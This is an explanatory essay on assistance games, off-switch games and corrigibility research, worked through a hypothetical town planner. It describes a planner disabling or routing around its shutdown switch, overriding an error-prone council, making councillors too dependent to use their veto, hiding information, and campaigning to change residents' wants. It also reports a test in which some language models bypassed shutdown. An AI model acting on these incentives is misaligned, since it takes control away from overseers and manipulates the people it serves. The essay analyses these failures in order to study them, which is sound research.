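In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) looked for games in which a machine can identify the goal from a single action and so avoid most of the planning. In their example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. The same problem can arise in the harbour town, where two small plots beside the river path are empty. A resident wants either trees on both, or trees on one and a kiosk on the other. She fills one plot and the planner fills the other. The planner initially believes there is a 20% chance that she wants trees on both.

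Suppose she does, and plants trees. A planner that assumes she acts as if she were alone reasons that someone who wanted one of each would also have started with trees half the time:

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The planner still considers a kiosk more likely, so it builds one. If she had started with a kiosk, it would have planted trees. She therefore can't get trees on both plots, whatever she does. This happens whenever the planner initially gives her actual goal a probability below one third, even if it assumes that she never makes a mistake.

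The planner does better if it expects her to consider how it will respond. A resident who wanted one of each would start with the kiosk, because that leaves no doubt about her goal. Starting with trees therefore shows that she wants trees on both plots, so the planner plants more. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this way of reasoning is optimal for the whole game if each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The computing time grows only in proportion to the product of three numbers: the possible goals, the person's available actions and the machine's available actions.

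The planner can be certain of the resident's goal only if she reasons perfectly. Suppose she expects the planner's responses to follow the noisy-choice model with β at 1. If her own β is also 1, planting trees raises the planner's belief in her goal from 20% to only 31%. If her β is 4, the belief rises to 62%, and if it is 10, to 95%. If she wants one of each but plants trees first without thinking about what that signals, a planner that treats her choice as a signal gives her trees on both plots. Lazarski and Fisac argue that their approach makes a robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate, but they have not tested it with human participants.

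### Computing time and missing goals

When the person and the machine each see only part of the world, finding the best pair of strategies is NEXP-hard, meaning the computing time can grow exponentially or worse with the size of the problem. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a simpler game that the same person and machine play many times. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts, and then the machine responds. They found efficient methods that, over many rounds, achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

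The pair may need many rounds to reach the 63% level. With the general method, halving their average shortfall from that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the machine agree in advance on a code that links her actions to its strategies, it takes about four times as many. The person's goals can change between rounds, but not in response to what the machine does.

The planner can also fail because the person's real goal is missing from its list. Suppose the resident wants the riverbank left as it is, but the list contains only the port and the park. When asked to choose between them, she picks the park because she dislikes it less, and the planner assigns a higher probability to her wanting a park. More questions of this kind can't correct the mistake, because a goal with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever she answers. REVOIR reduces this risk by letting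 the language model propose new goals during the conversation, but this helps only if the model proposes the right one.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong estimate of a person's goal can lead an assistant to do direct harm. It proposes that the assistant instead increase the person's empowerment, meaning their ability to influence what happens around them. On the riverbank, this might favour clearing the sheds and keeping both plans possible, but it would not determine which one to build.

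### When a helpful assistant hides information

Lang and colleagues showed that training on people's feedback can teach an assistant to hide error messages. An assistance game can have the opposite effect. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software with a 50% chance of success. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only if the installation worked, so her expected payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though it may reveal a failure.

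However, Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why an assistant that fully shares a person's goal might interfere with what she sees. They define interference as choosing an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effects.

The assistant may know something that the user doesn't. Suppose a user has to choose from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work on her computer. It leads her to a good choice by hiding the ones that don't. A harbour planner could similarly leave out park designs that would stand on polluted ground. If the assistant can tell the user what it knows, they can do equally well without it hiding anything.

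An AI planner may also want to learn the preferences of the person it is helping. Suppose she is choosing between two park designs, and the planner will later have to decide between a park and a port. If she always picks the option she likes most, her choice shows nothing about ports. The planner could learn more by presenting one of the parks to her as a port. It doesn't need this trick if the two can send each other messages.

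The third reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose the worse of two plans is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A summary shows only which plan is better, while the full report also gives its value. With β at 1, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the full report, because she often picks the wrong plan when she learns that the difference is only 1. This result comes from the noisy-choice model, and Emmons and colleagues have not tested it on people.

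They also simulated a person choosing among five products. When the assistant had no information that the person lacked, hiding products only reduced the payoff. The more information it had, the more hiding some products helped. If the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid all but one product, in effect choosing for the person.

If a person knows the assistant's strategy, hidden information can leave her more uncertain but doesn't mislead her. Few residents would know a planner's strategy that well. Communication is also less reliable in practice than in the theorems, since messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For example, the harbour planner could list the designs it left out and why it left out each one.

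### From a Minecraft house to a riverbank

All these results concern one person and one machine. A town would first have to combine its residents' goals, and residents who disagree have reasons to exaggerate what they want. The person in Minecraft has a complete blueprint and can recognise a wrong block immediately. Nobody knows in that detail what the town should look like in twenty years, and a mistake in the port's design may take a decade to show.

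AssistanceZero's training took about 8 million simulated steps, enough for more than 5,000 full-length building sessions. The council can't simulate its decision this way, because nobody has a tested model of how thousands of residents would respond to a planner over twenty years. The guarantees for repeated games don't help much either, since the town chooses a use for its riverbank only once.

The council can already calculate what a question is worth in a simple way. Suppose the right plan is worth 10 million more to the town than the wrong one, and the planner is 60% sure that the port is the right plan. A survey that identifies the right plan 80% of the time is then worth up to 2 million. If the planner is instead 90% sure, the same survey is worth nothing, because neither result would change the plan. The council needs to check how well founded the planner's confidence is before it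 lets the planner decide whether to ask the town.

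## Accepting correction and shutdown

Asking the town does little good if the planner can ignore the answer. Suppose the harbour council lets the planner direct the riverbank works from day to day and keeps a switch in the town hall that turns the planner off. Russell writes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the same way, a planner with a fixed score can't bring about a high-scoring future once it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, whatever the score rewards.

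Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about what people want would remove this reason. Their model is an assistance game with a single decision. The machine has a step in mind and can do one of three things:

- **Act:** it takes the step without giving the person a chance to object, for instance by disabling the switch.
- **Defer:** it proposes the step and waits, and the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
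- **Stop:** it switches itself off.

### Why an uncertain planner defers

Suppose the planner plans to start dredging. It estimates a 70% chance that dredging is worth +4 to the town and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Stopping is worth 0, and the council knows which case is true.

- Acting: 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0
- Deferring to a council that never errs: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

Deferring is better by 1.8, the expected loss that the council's veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than acting or stopping, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the step being good and some to it being bad. The reasoning is the same as for the value of a question.

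The result holds only if the council's decision depends on what the step is worth. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the planner would do better to act.

Councils also make mistakes. If the council gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 1.0, as long as e is below about 39%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the two kinds of mistake separately, since a person may be better at recognising good steps than bad ones. In the town, if the council approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 1.0. The planner then loses nothing by asking, but the council has no real control over it.

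### How confidence weakens deference

As the planner becomes more confident that dredging is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Confidence that the step is good | Acting | Deferring to a faultless council | Deferring wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 3.990 | 3.996 | 0.15% |

When the planner is 99% sure that a step is good, the council's veto prevents an expected loss of only 0.06, while each mistaken veto loses 4. Under the noisy-choice model with β at 1, the council would veto a good step 1.8% of the time and approve a bad one 0.25% of the time. Few real councils are that reliable, but the planner would still overrule this one, because acting is worth 3.90 and deferring 3.89. It would bypass even a faultless council if waiting for the next meeting reduced the expected value by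 more than 0.06.

A machine that is completely certain of what a person wants defers only if that person never errs. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

Designers could keep the planner less sure than the evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful. Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence, the designers hold the planner at 70%, and the council errs 20% of the time. The planner defers and gains 3.6 − 4.2 × 0.2 = 2.76 on average, instead of the 3.0 it would have gained by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the machine has more actions to choose from.

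### Fully updated deference

The LessWrong entry *updated deference* sets out Yudkowsky's objection to this approach, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is uncertain about its goal can do better by learning everything it can from people and then pursuing the goal itself than by obeying them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now.

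The town example illustrates why the planner needn't be confident yet. Suppose it is still only 70% sure about dredging, and the council errs 10% of the time. The planner could also block the switch, study the town for a year at a loss of 0.1, and then decide with a 1% error rate.

- Deferring now: 2.8 − 4.6 × 0.10 = 2.34
- Blocking the switch and studying: 2.8 − 4.6 × 0.01 − 0.1 ≈ 2.65

The planner blocks the switch because it expects to become a better judge than the council. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information about the goal. If a machine had other sources, they wrote, it might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

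Designers can't solve the problem by preventing the planner from learning. If the planner can't learn what people want from their behaviour, it can't learn it from their use of the off switch either, so it has no reason to obey when they press it. Russell concedes that uncertainty a machine can never resolve makes no practical difference.

### Whether a certain planner still needs a switch

One reply is that a machine does no harm by acting if its certainty is justified. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Russell argued that a machine would become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. If its final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably be much better off than if they had relied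 on their own efforts. Russell also objected that continuing to observe is itself an action, so an uncertain machine should ask permission for that too unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is right. He thinks every learning rule anyone can now write down would settle on a goal far from human values, and that the machine would then prevent people from changing the rule. A perfect rule would produce a machine that did what people wanted, but people still could not correct it.

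Their main disagreement is therefore about whether a machine can form a wrong idea of people's goals that no evidence will correct. Earlier results suggest that it can. If the planner gives a goal zero probability, no evidence can raise it, and if its model of human choice is wrong, more data can make it more confident in the wrong answer. Russell's 99.9% measures what people receive, which designers can't observe in advance. They can observe agreement with people's answers, but in the drawer experiment high agreement didn't prevent failure. Russell's objection about observing is also less reassuring if people's answers are unreliable. In the example above, the planner has already compared asking with studying and found studying better.

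Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a machine that knew a person's utility function exactly could lack a fact that the person knows. For example, the harbour master might remember a buried fuel tank that appears on no map. The planner could do without an off switch only if it were right about the results of its actions as well as the town's wishes.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that even a correct and benevolent goal can give a machine a reason to weaken human control. Suppose the planner maximises the total welfare of 9,000 residents, and nine councillors hold the veto. The planner could make the nine so dependent on its advice that they never used the veto, so that the council still met and voted but was no longer in charge. This would lower total welfare by at most the councillors' own share, or 0.1%, so the planner would gain if it expected vetoes to lower the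 total by more than that.

Clark's argument, made in a single-author preprint, assumes that the machine places no value on oversight as a way to catch its own mistakes. A planner that expected the harbour master to know things it didn't would have a reason to keep the veto working. Clark also acknowledges that showing that an incentive exists doesn't establish how strongly a real system would act on it.

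### Planners with a fault in the score

The off-switch result assumes that the designers have described the possible goals correctly. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines what happens when they haven't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for the assistance game.

In the harbour example, suppose dredging is worth 2 if the residents don't mind losing their fishing grounds and −50 if they do. Both cases are equally likely, and only the council knows which is true. Repairing the old quay is worth 1 either way. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the planner calculates that dredging is worth 54 if the residents mind losing their fishing grounds.

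The faulty planner values dredging at either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the planner is faulty and the residents care, which lowers the expected result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the expected result would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the town would do better not to use the planner.

An off switch doesn't help if the planner decides whether to obey it. Its faulty score always ranks dredging above stopping, so the planner treats an order to stop as a random mistake and keeps dredging.

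Carey then considers a machine hard-coded to stop when told to. The council orders the quay repair and uses the switch if the planner starts to dredge. The result is 1 when the planner works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the planner can get around the switch, for example by running the dredger from a ship that the switch doesn't control, the expected result is negative again.

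Rewarding the planner for stopping creates other problems. If the reward for shutting down is large, a planner that works properly also shuts down, and the town gets nothing. Carey also tests a simple form of utility indifference, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. On shutdown, the planner receives whatever reward it would have expected from continuing. It then has no reason to resist an order, but a tiny advantage can still lead it to avoid the switch. The planner leaves the switch alone if getting around it costs slightly more, but it uses the switch's wiring elsewhere if that saves a little money.

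Another proposed safeguard has the machine follow human instructions at first, and permanently if its model predicts them badly. This fails if the machine can't tell two actions apart. Suppose its software records both "open the lock gate" and "close the lock gate" as "operate the lock gate". It predicts every instruction correctly, starts choosing its own actions, and then always opens the gate.

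Carey chose the numbers to produce failures, so they don't indicate how often such faults would occur. But they show a weakness in relying on uncertainty, because the same fault that makes a shutdown switch necessary can also make the planner ignore it. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module with code that engineers can verify. The module should work even if the rest of the system has large errors, and the machine should have a small reason to keep it and none to remove it.

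### Unreliable and undecided people

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that even a small rate of human error can end an AI's deference, even when the score has no fault. In his example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it is worth 40 on average, while asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because Rob mishears her or she misjudges her own wishes, Rob does better to book without asking.

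Rob might still listen to Alice. Neth distinguishes between learning and deferring. Learning gives Rob information and leaves him free to act on it, while deferring commits him to do what Alice says. If her answers mislead 2% of the time, Rob books the hotel whatever she says.

This makes Rob's behaviour depend on his starting beliefs about what Alice wants. Neth argues that getting those beliefs right is presumably as hard as specifying a correct score. This undermines much of the case for uncertainty, which was supposed to keep machines under control even when designers couldn't write down the right score.

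Some machines may not value new information. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. So can agents that use ranges of probabilities or doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly. Designers might want any of these features for other reasons.

Neth argues that even if the planner defers almost all the time, one exception could be catastrophic if the result is permanent. Dredging the river is an example of a permanent step. The table of confidence levels supports Neth's concern, because the exceptions occur when the planner is most confident, whether or not it is right.

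Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use a more realistic model of error, in which people confuse options of nearly equal value. Their machine learns the person's utilities from comparisons, using a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. They prove that when people err this way, the machine will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty. Many preference models, including ordinary neural networks, produce a single score for each option. A planner that treats that score as exact has no reason to defer to people who make mistakes.

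*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, adds that a person may be unable to compare some options. If she is forced to choose, she may pick at random and later reverse her choice, and a machine wrongly treats the reversal as poor judgement.

Suppose a resident can't compare the plans in half of the council's questions and never errs on the rest. If the planner asks everything twice, a quarter of her answers change. If it attributes these changes to a constant error rate, it estimates that rate at about 15%. When the planner is 90% confident in the dredging, it defers to her only if her error rate is below 14%, so it would overrule her even on questions she always answers correctly. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the mistake, but the planner would then need a way to represent gaps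 in her preferences.

### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the machine each have private information. In this version, the machine may avoid oversight even if it shares the person's goal and the person never makes a reasoning error.

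In their example, an assistant has code that deletes files on only one kind of computer, old or new, and only the user knows which kind she has. The right code has a payoff of 3 on an old computer and 5 on a new one. Code for old computers fails harmlessly on a new one, for a payoff of -1, while code for new computers crashes an old one, for a payoff of -5. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to approve only if her computer is new, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs code for old computers immediately and asks only before running code for new ones, the average is 1.75.

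A machine loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

The harbour works can show how. The planner is ready to build a wall and knows whether the ground is sand or clay. The council knows something about which building firm is free. They can exchange only a request and a yes-or-no answer. All six cases are equally likely, and the table gives the value of building in each.

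| Firm | Sand | Clay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | −1 |

At first the council knows only whether the firm is C. The planner does best by always asking, and the council approves unless the firm is C. The average is (4 − 3 + 0 + 5) / 6 = 1.

Then the council learns exactly which firm is free. If the planner starts work immediately on sand and asks only on clay, the council can infer from a request that the ground is clay, so it knows to reject firm A. The average rises to (4 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 6 ≈ 1.33. The council is now better informed, but the planner consults it half as often.

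The town gains from this change if the planner's goal is right. If the goal has a fault like the one Carey described, the council has lost half its chances to notice. A simple remedy in this case is to let the planner report the type of ground, since either side can safely make the decision once it has all the other's information. However, Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can also reduce deference.

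*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under strong conditions, a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should. Among other things, the machine must know what the person has observed, and the person must never request shutdown unnecessarily. A planner for a whole town would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

### A separate rule for shutdown

A planner's obedience need not depend on its uncertainty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two older alternatives, indifference and ignorance. Carey tested indifference. Ignorance makes a planner behave as if it would never be shut down. Such a planner has no reason to guard its off switch, but it also has no reason to leave the riverbank safe before an inspection at which the council may stop the works.

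*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires a machine that already tries to serve a person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to that goal and neither prevents a shutdown button from being pressed nor causes it to be pressed.

A simpler approach, adding a bonus for obedience to the planner's score, fails when disobeying scores higher. If obeying is worth 10 and finishing the port is worth 12, the planner finishes the port. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that no single running total of reward can guarantee that a machine maximising it will meet every standard requirement for accepting correction in all the environments the paper considers. In these environments, the machine can switch itself off for a reward of 0 or rewire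 its reward to a very high value.

*Core Safety Values* therefore ranks safety above the task, as do Benavoli and colleagues. The planner first compares plans by whether they obey the shutdown order and uses the task score only to break ties, so finishing the port can't justify ignoring the order, however valuable the port is. These preferences are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only when the earlier ones match.

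Strict priority can make a planner much less useful. If one plan has a 99.90% chance of keeping the switch working and another has 99.91%, the planner picks the second even if the town loses the whole port as a result. Designers could accept any plan above 99.9%, but they would then have to decide how much risk to allow.

A shutdown can also cause harm at the wrong moment, such as when a lock gate is half closed in a storm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore forbids machines from preventing shutdown requests in specified circumstances, rather than always. It also lets them encourage shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. This makes the rule more practical, but somebody has to define the circumstances, and a planner with false beliefs may wrongly conclude that they don't apply.

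Giving the rule priority in theory doesn't ensure that a trained system will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues cite a test by Schlatter and others, who warned language models that starting the next task would shut them down. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take priority, than when it was in the user's message.

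### Preferences between histories of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *The shutdown problem* (2024) why ordinary goals make shutdown difficult. A machine that cares whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the pressing, depending on which it prefers. His theorems suggest that a machine with enough preferences to be useful will often care about the button in this way, and may act on that preference even when doing so means giving up something else it values.

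Thornley proposes giving the machine preferences only between histories of equal length, where a history ends when the machine shuts down. It can prefer one twenty-year history to another, but it has no preference between a one-year history and a twenty-year one.

Suppose the council may stop the planner after year 1, and otherwise the planner works until year 20. The planner could spend some of the budget on weakening the off switch.

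| | Chance of a stop after year 1 | Value if stopped | Value if not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Weaken the switch | 10% | 0.8 | 9.8 |

An ordinary planner calculates a value of 5.5 for leaving the switch alone and 8.9 for weakening it, so it weakens the switch. Thornley's planner compares the two options separately for each history length. Leaving the switch alone is better for both lengths, with 1.0 against 0.8 for the shorter history and 10.0 against 9.8 for the longer one, and the planner gains nothing by making the longer history more likely. This comparison requires that both lengths remain possible under either option.

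Clark acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to such a machine, because no single number can represent its preferences. The design also doesn't depend on the machine being uncertain about its goal, so the design wouldn't weaken as the machine learned more about what people want.

The main drawback is that the planner can't prepare sensibly for a likely shutdown. Suppose a small repair is worth 3 if the council stops the planner after year 1 and 5 if it doesn't, while a deep excavation is worth −2 or 12. The repair is better for the shorter run and the excavation for the longer one, so the rule alone doesn't decide between them. Designers could complete the rule by giving the two lengths equal weight, however likely each is. The planner would then choose the excavation, which averages 5 to the repair's 4. But if an election makes a stop 95% likely, the excavation will probably leave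 the town with a hole in its riverbank. Its expected value is −1.3, compared with 3.1 for the repair.

The rule also leaves gaps in safety. The planner won't give anything up to weaken the switch, or to repair a broken one. When Nate Soares and colleagues first described the shutdown problem in 2015, they included a tendency to repair safety measures among the behaviors they wanted. And if rewiring the town hall saves a little money and happens to disconnect the switch, the planner prefers the rewiring at both lengths. Designers would still need a separate rule to protect the switch, which would make the planner less useful.

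## Preferences that change, and planners that change them

A planner that doesn't interfere with its off switch and takes account of every answer people give can still serve them badly, because it can change what they answer. Suppose a resident of the harbour town values the park at 1.0 and the port at 0. At almost no cost, the planner could run a campaign about the town's seafaring past that would lead her to value the port at 1.2.

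| Plan | Scored by her present wants | Scored by her wants afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Build the park | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Run the campaign, then build the port | 0 | 1.2 |

The park scores 1.0 by her present wants and 1.0 by her later wants, while the campaign and port together score 0 and 1.2. The planner that made residents crave a fountain acted on a small doubt about what they truly wanted, but this one needs no such doubt. It correctly forecasts that she will be pleased with the port, so better data about her wants would only help it design a better campaign.

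### A model in which wants can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of step-by-step decisions so that a person's mind can change along with the world. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- states of the world, s;
- cognitive states of the person, θ, which include preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement;
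- the system's actions, a;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next s and the next θ after each action;
- a reward R_θ(s, a, s′), which is how a person in cognitive state θ values a step from s to s′.

We can evaluate any step by any θ, including a step that happens while the person has a different θ. So the resident can say today what she thinks of building a port for a future self who would like it. If one course of action is best by every θ she could reach, the planner should take it. If no course of action meets that test, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

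Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories.

| The system's action | Value to Bob as he is | Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Does nothing | 10 | −100 |

If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and three steps of doing nothing total 30. The system therefore converts him, even though he would hate the idea beforehand.

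Designers can write the problem as an ordinary model by treating Bob's state of mind as part of the world and adding θ to s. But Carroll and colleagues argue that they must first decide which Bob judges each step. The obvious choice, Bob as he is at that moment, leads to his conversion.

### Eight ways to decide whose wants count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. The table applies them to the resident, with three more assumptions. Without the planner, the riverbank stays empty and her wants don't change. The empty riverbank is worth 0.3 to her with or without a campaign. The park would be worth 0.5 to her after a campaign.

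| Definition | Whose wants count | Choice in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment, added up | Campaign and port |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Campaign and port |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Park |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Park |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the planner | Park |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the planner must not alter how they develop | Park |
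| Privileged reward | One set that the designers pick | Park or port, depending on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Park |

Most of the definitions look safe here, but each goes wrong in some other case.

The first three definitions judge an outcome by what the person wants when it happens, or later. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time definition, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when they click. The final-reward definition is even more open to abuse, since it ignores everything people wanted earlier. In Bob's case, a single step is enough to make converting him score higher, because the converted Bob rates his conversion at 100, while the unconverted Bob rates being left alone at only 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it,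 when it may already have swayed them. The myopic definition removes any gain from plans whose rewards come later, but it still rewards influence that works immediately, and it makes the system less capable.

A planner that judges outcomes by a person's earlier preferences gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it can keep the person from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, then under the initial-reward definition the system should keep him one, and convert him again if he drifts away. Retraining the preference model from scratch every year may not help, because Bob would give the same answers each time.

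A system that follows this definition can also drive people away from the wants it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would come to hate the life. A system that scores outcomes by his original ambition urges him to write, and keeps urging him even after his wants have changed and each step scores −10 by his new ones. The natural-shifts definition leads to the same mistake, because Derek would have kept longing to be a poet without the system. The constrained definition avoids it by forbidding the system to change how Derek's wants develop. Under that constraint, the best option in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples is to do nothing.

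The last two definitions don't tie the score to a particular moment. A privileged reward works well if the designers pick the right wants, but someone has to defend that choice. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal of this kind. Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, a course of action is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as having no system under every set of wants the person could reach. ParetoUD then picks a Pareto-optimal course from the acceptable ones, treating each set of wants as a separate person. The port fails this test because the resident now values it below an empty riverbank. The park passes because it scores 1.0 before a campaign and 0.5 after one, while the empty riverbank scores 0.3 both times.

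That margin is easily lost. If a possible campaign would leave her valuing the park at 0.2, the park fails too, and the riverbank stays empty even if nobody runs the campaign. Carroll and colleagues give five examples, and ParetoUD departs from the default in only one, where it makes a man anxious enough about dehydration to drink more water. They mark even that result as hard to assess.

### How far ahead the planner looks

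A designer might hope to remove the incentive by choosing how many years the planner counts. Suppose the park is worth 1.0 a year to the resident, starting in the first year. The campaign takes a year, during which nothing is built, and then the port is worth 1.2 a year to her for ten years. After that she sees what the campaign did to the town and to her, and the port is worth 0 to her from then on. The planner scores each year by what she wants in that year.

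| Years counted | Park | Campaign and port | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | Park |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 | Campaign and port |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | Park |

The planner runs the campaign if it looks ten years ahead, but not if it looks five or twenty. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects that together produce such reversals. A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible, gives the planner time to regain the score it loses by influencing someone, and brings any later damage into the score.

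If the resident's preferences didn't change, the campaign would win by 22.8 to 20 over twenty years. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two sets of wants, where the system can move a person from the first to the second but never back. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, a planner that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. This is because the loss from making the change occurs only once, while the gain recurs every year.

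Very short horizons lead to clickbait, because a recommender that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for users losing trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The best horizon therefore depends on when the harms of influence appear, which designers may not know.

### Chatbots that researchers told to persuade

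All this would matter little if people's values were hard to change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how far a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements when instructed to. They recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one with incomplete data. Each of the other 53 participants completed eight rounds. In each round, the participant read about an event, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the event again.

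In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the event under hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated all eight events again. The table shows their average ratings.

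| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. For stricter judgements, d was 1.58 just after the conversation. Two weeks later it was 2.27 in the results but 2.07 in the abstract. For more lenient judgements in the full sample, d was 0.83 just after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

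The effect is smaller when both directions are pooled. After two weeks, ratings had moved in the chatbot's direction by an average of 16% of their starting value, compared with a 3% change in the neutral rounds (d = 0.41). Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently.

The design also favours finding an effect, because the chatbot's aim depended on the first rating, and a person who happens to give an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this using rounds with the neutral chatbot in which the first rating was on the same side of 5. Those ratings did not change significantly during the conversation, so the immediate effect looks real. By the follow-up, however, neutral ratings that started above 5 had also fallen. The researchers don't report how the total change over two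 weeks compares with the change in these matched rounds, so the size of the lasting effect is uncertain. The neutral chatbot also never discussed the event, so part of the shift may come from thinking about it for five minutes.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but someone can notice an attempt to persuade and still like the persuader.

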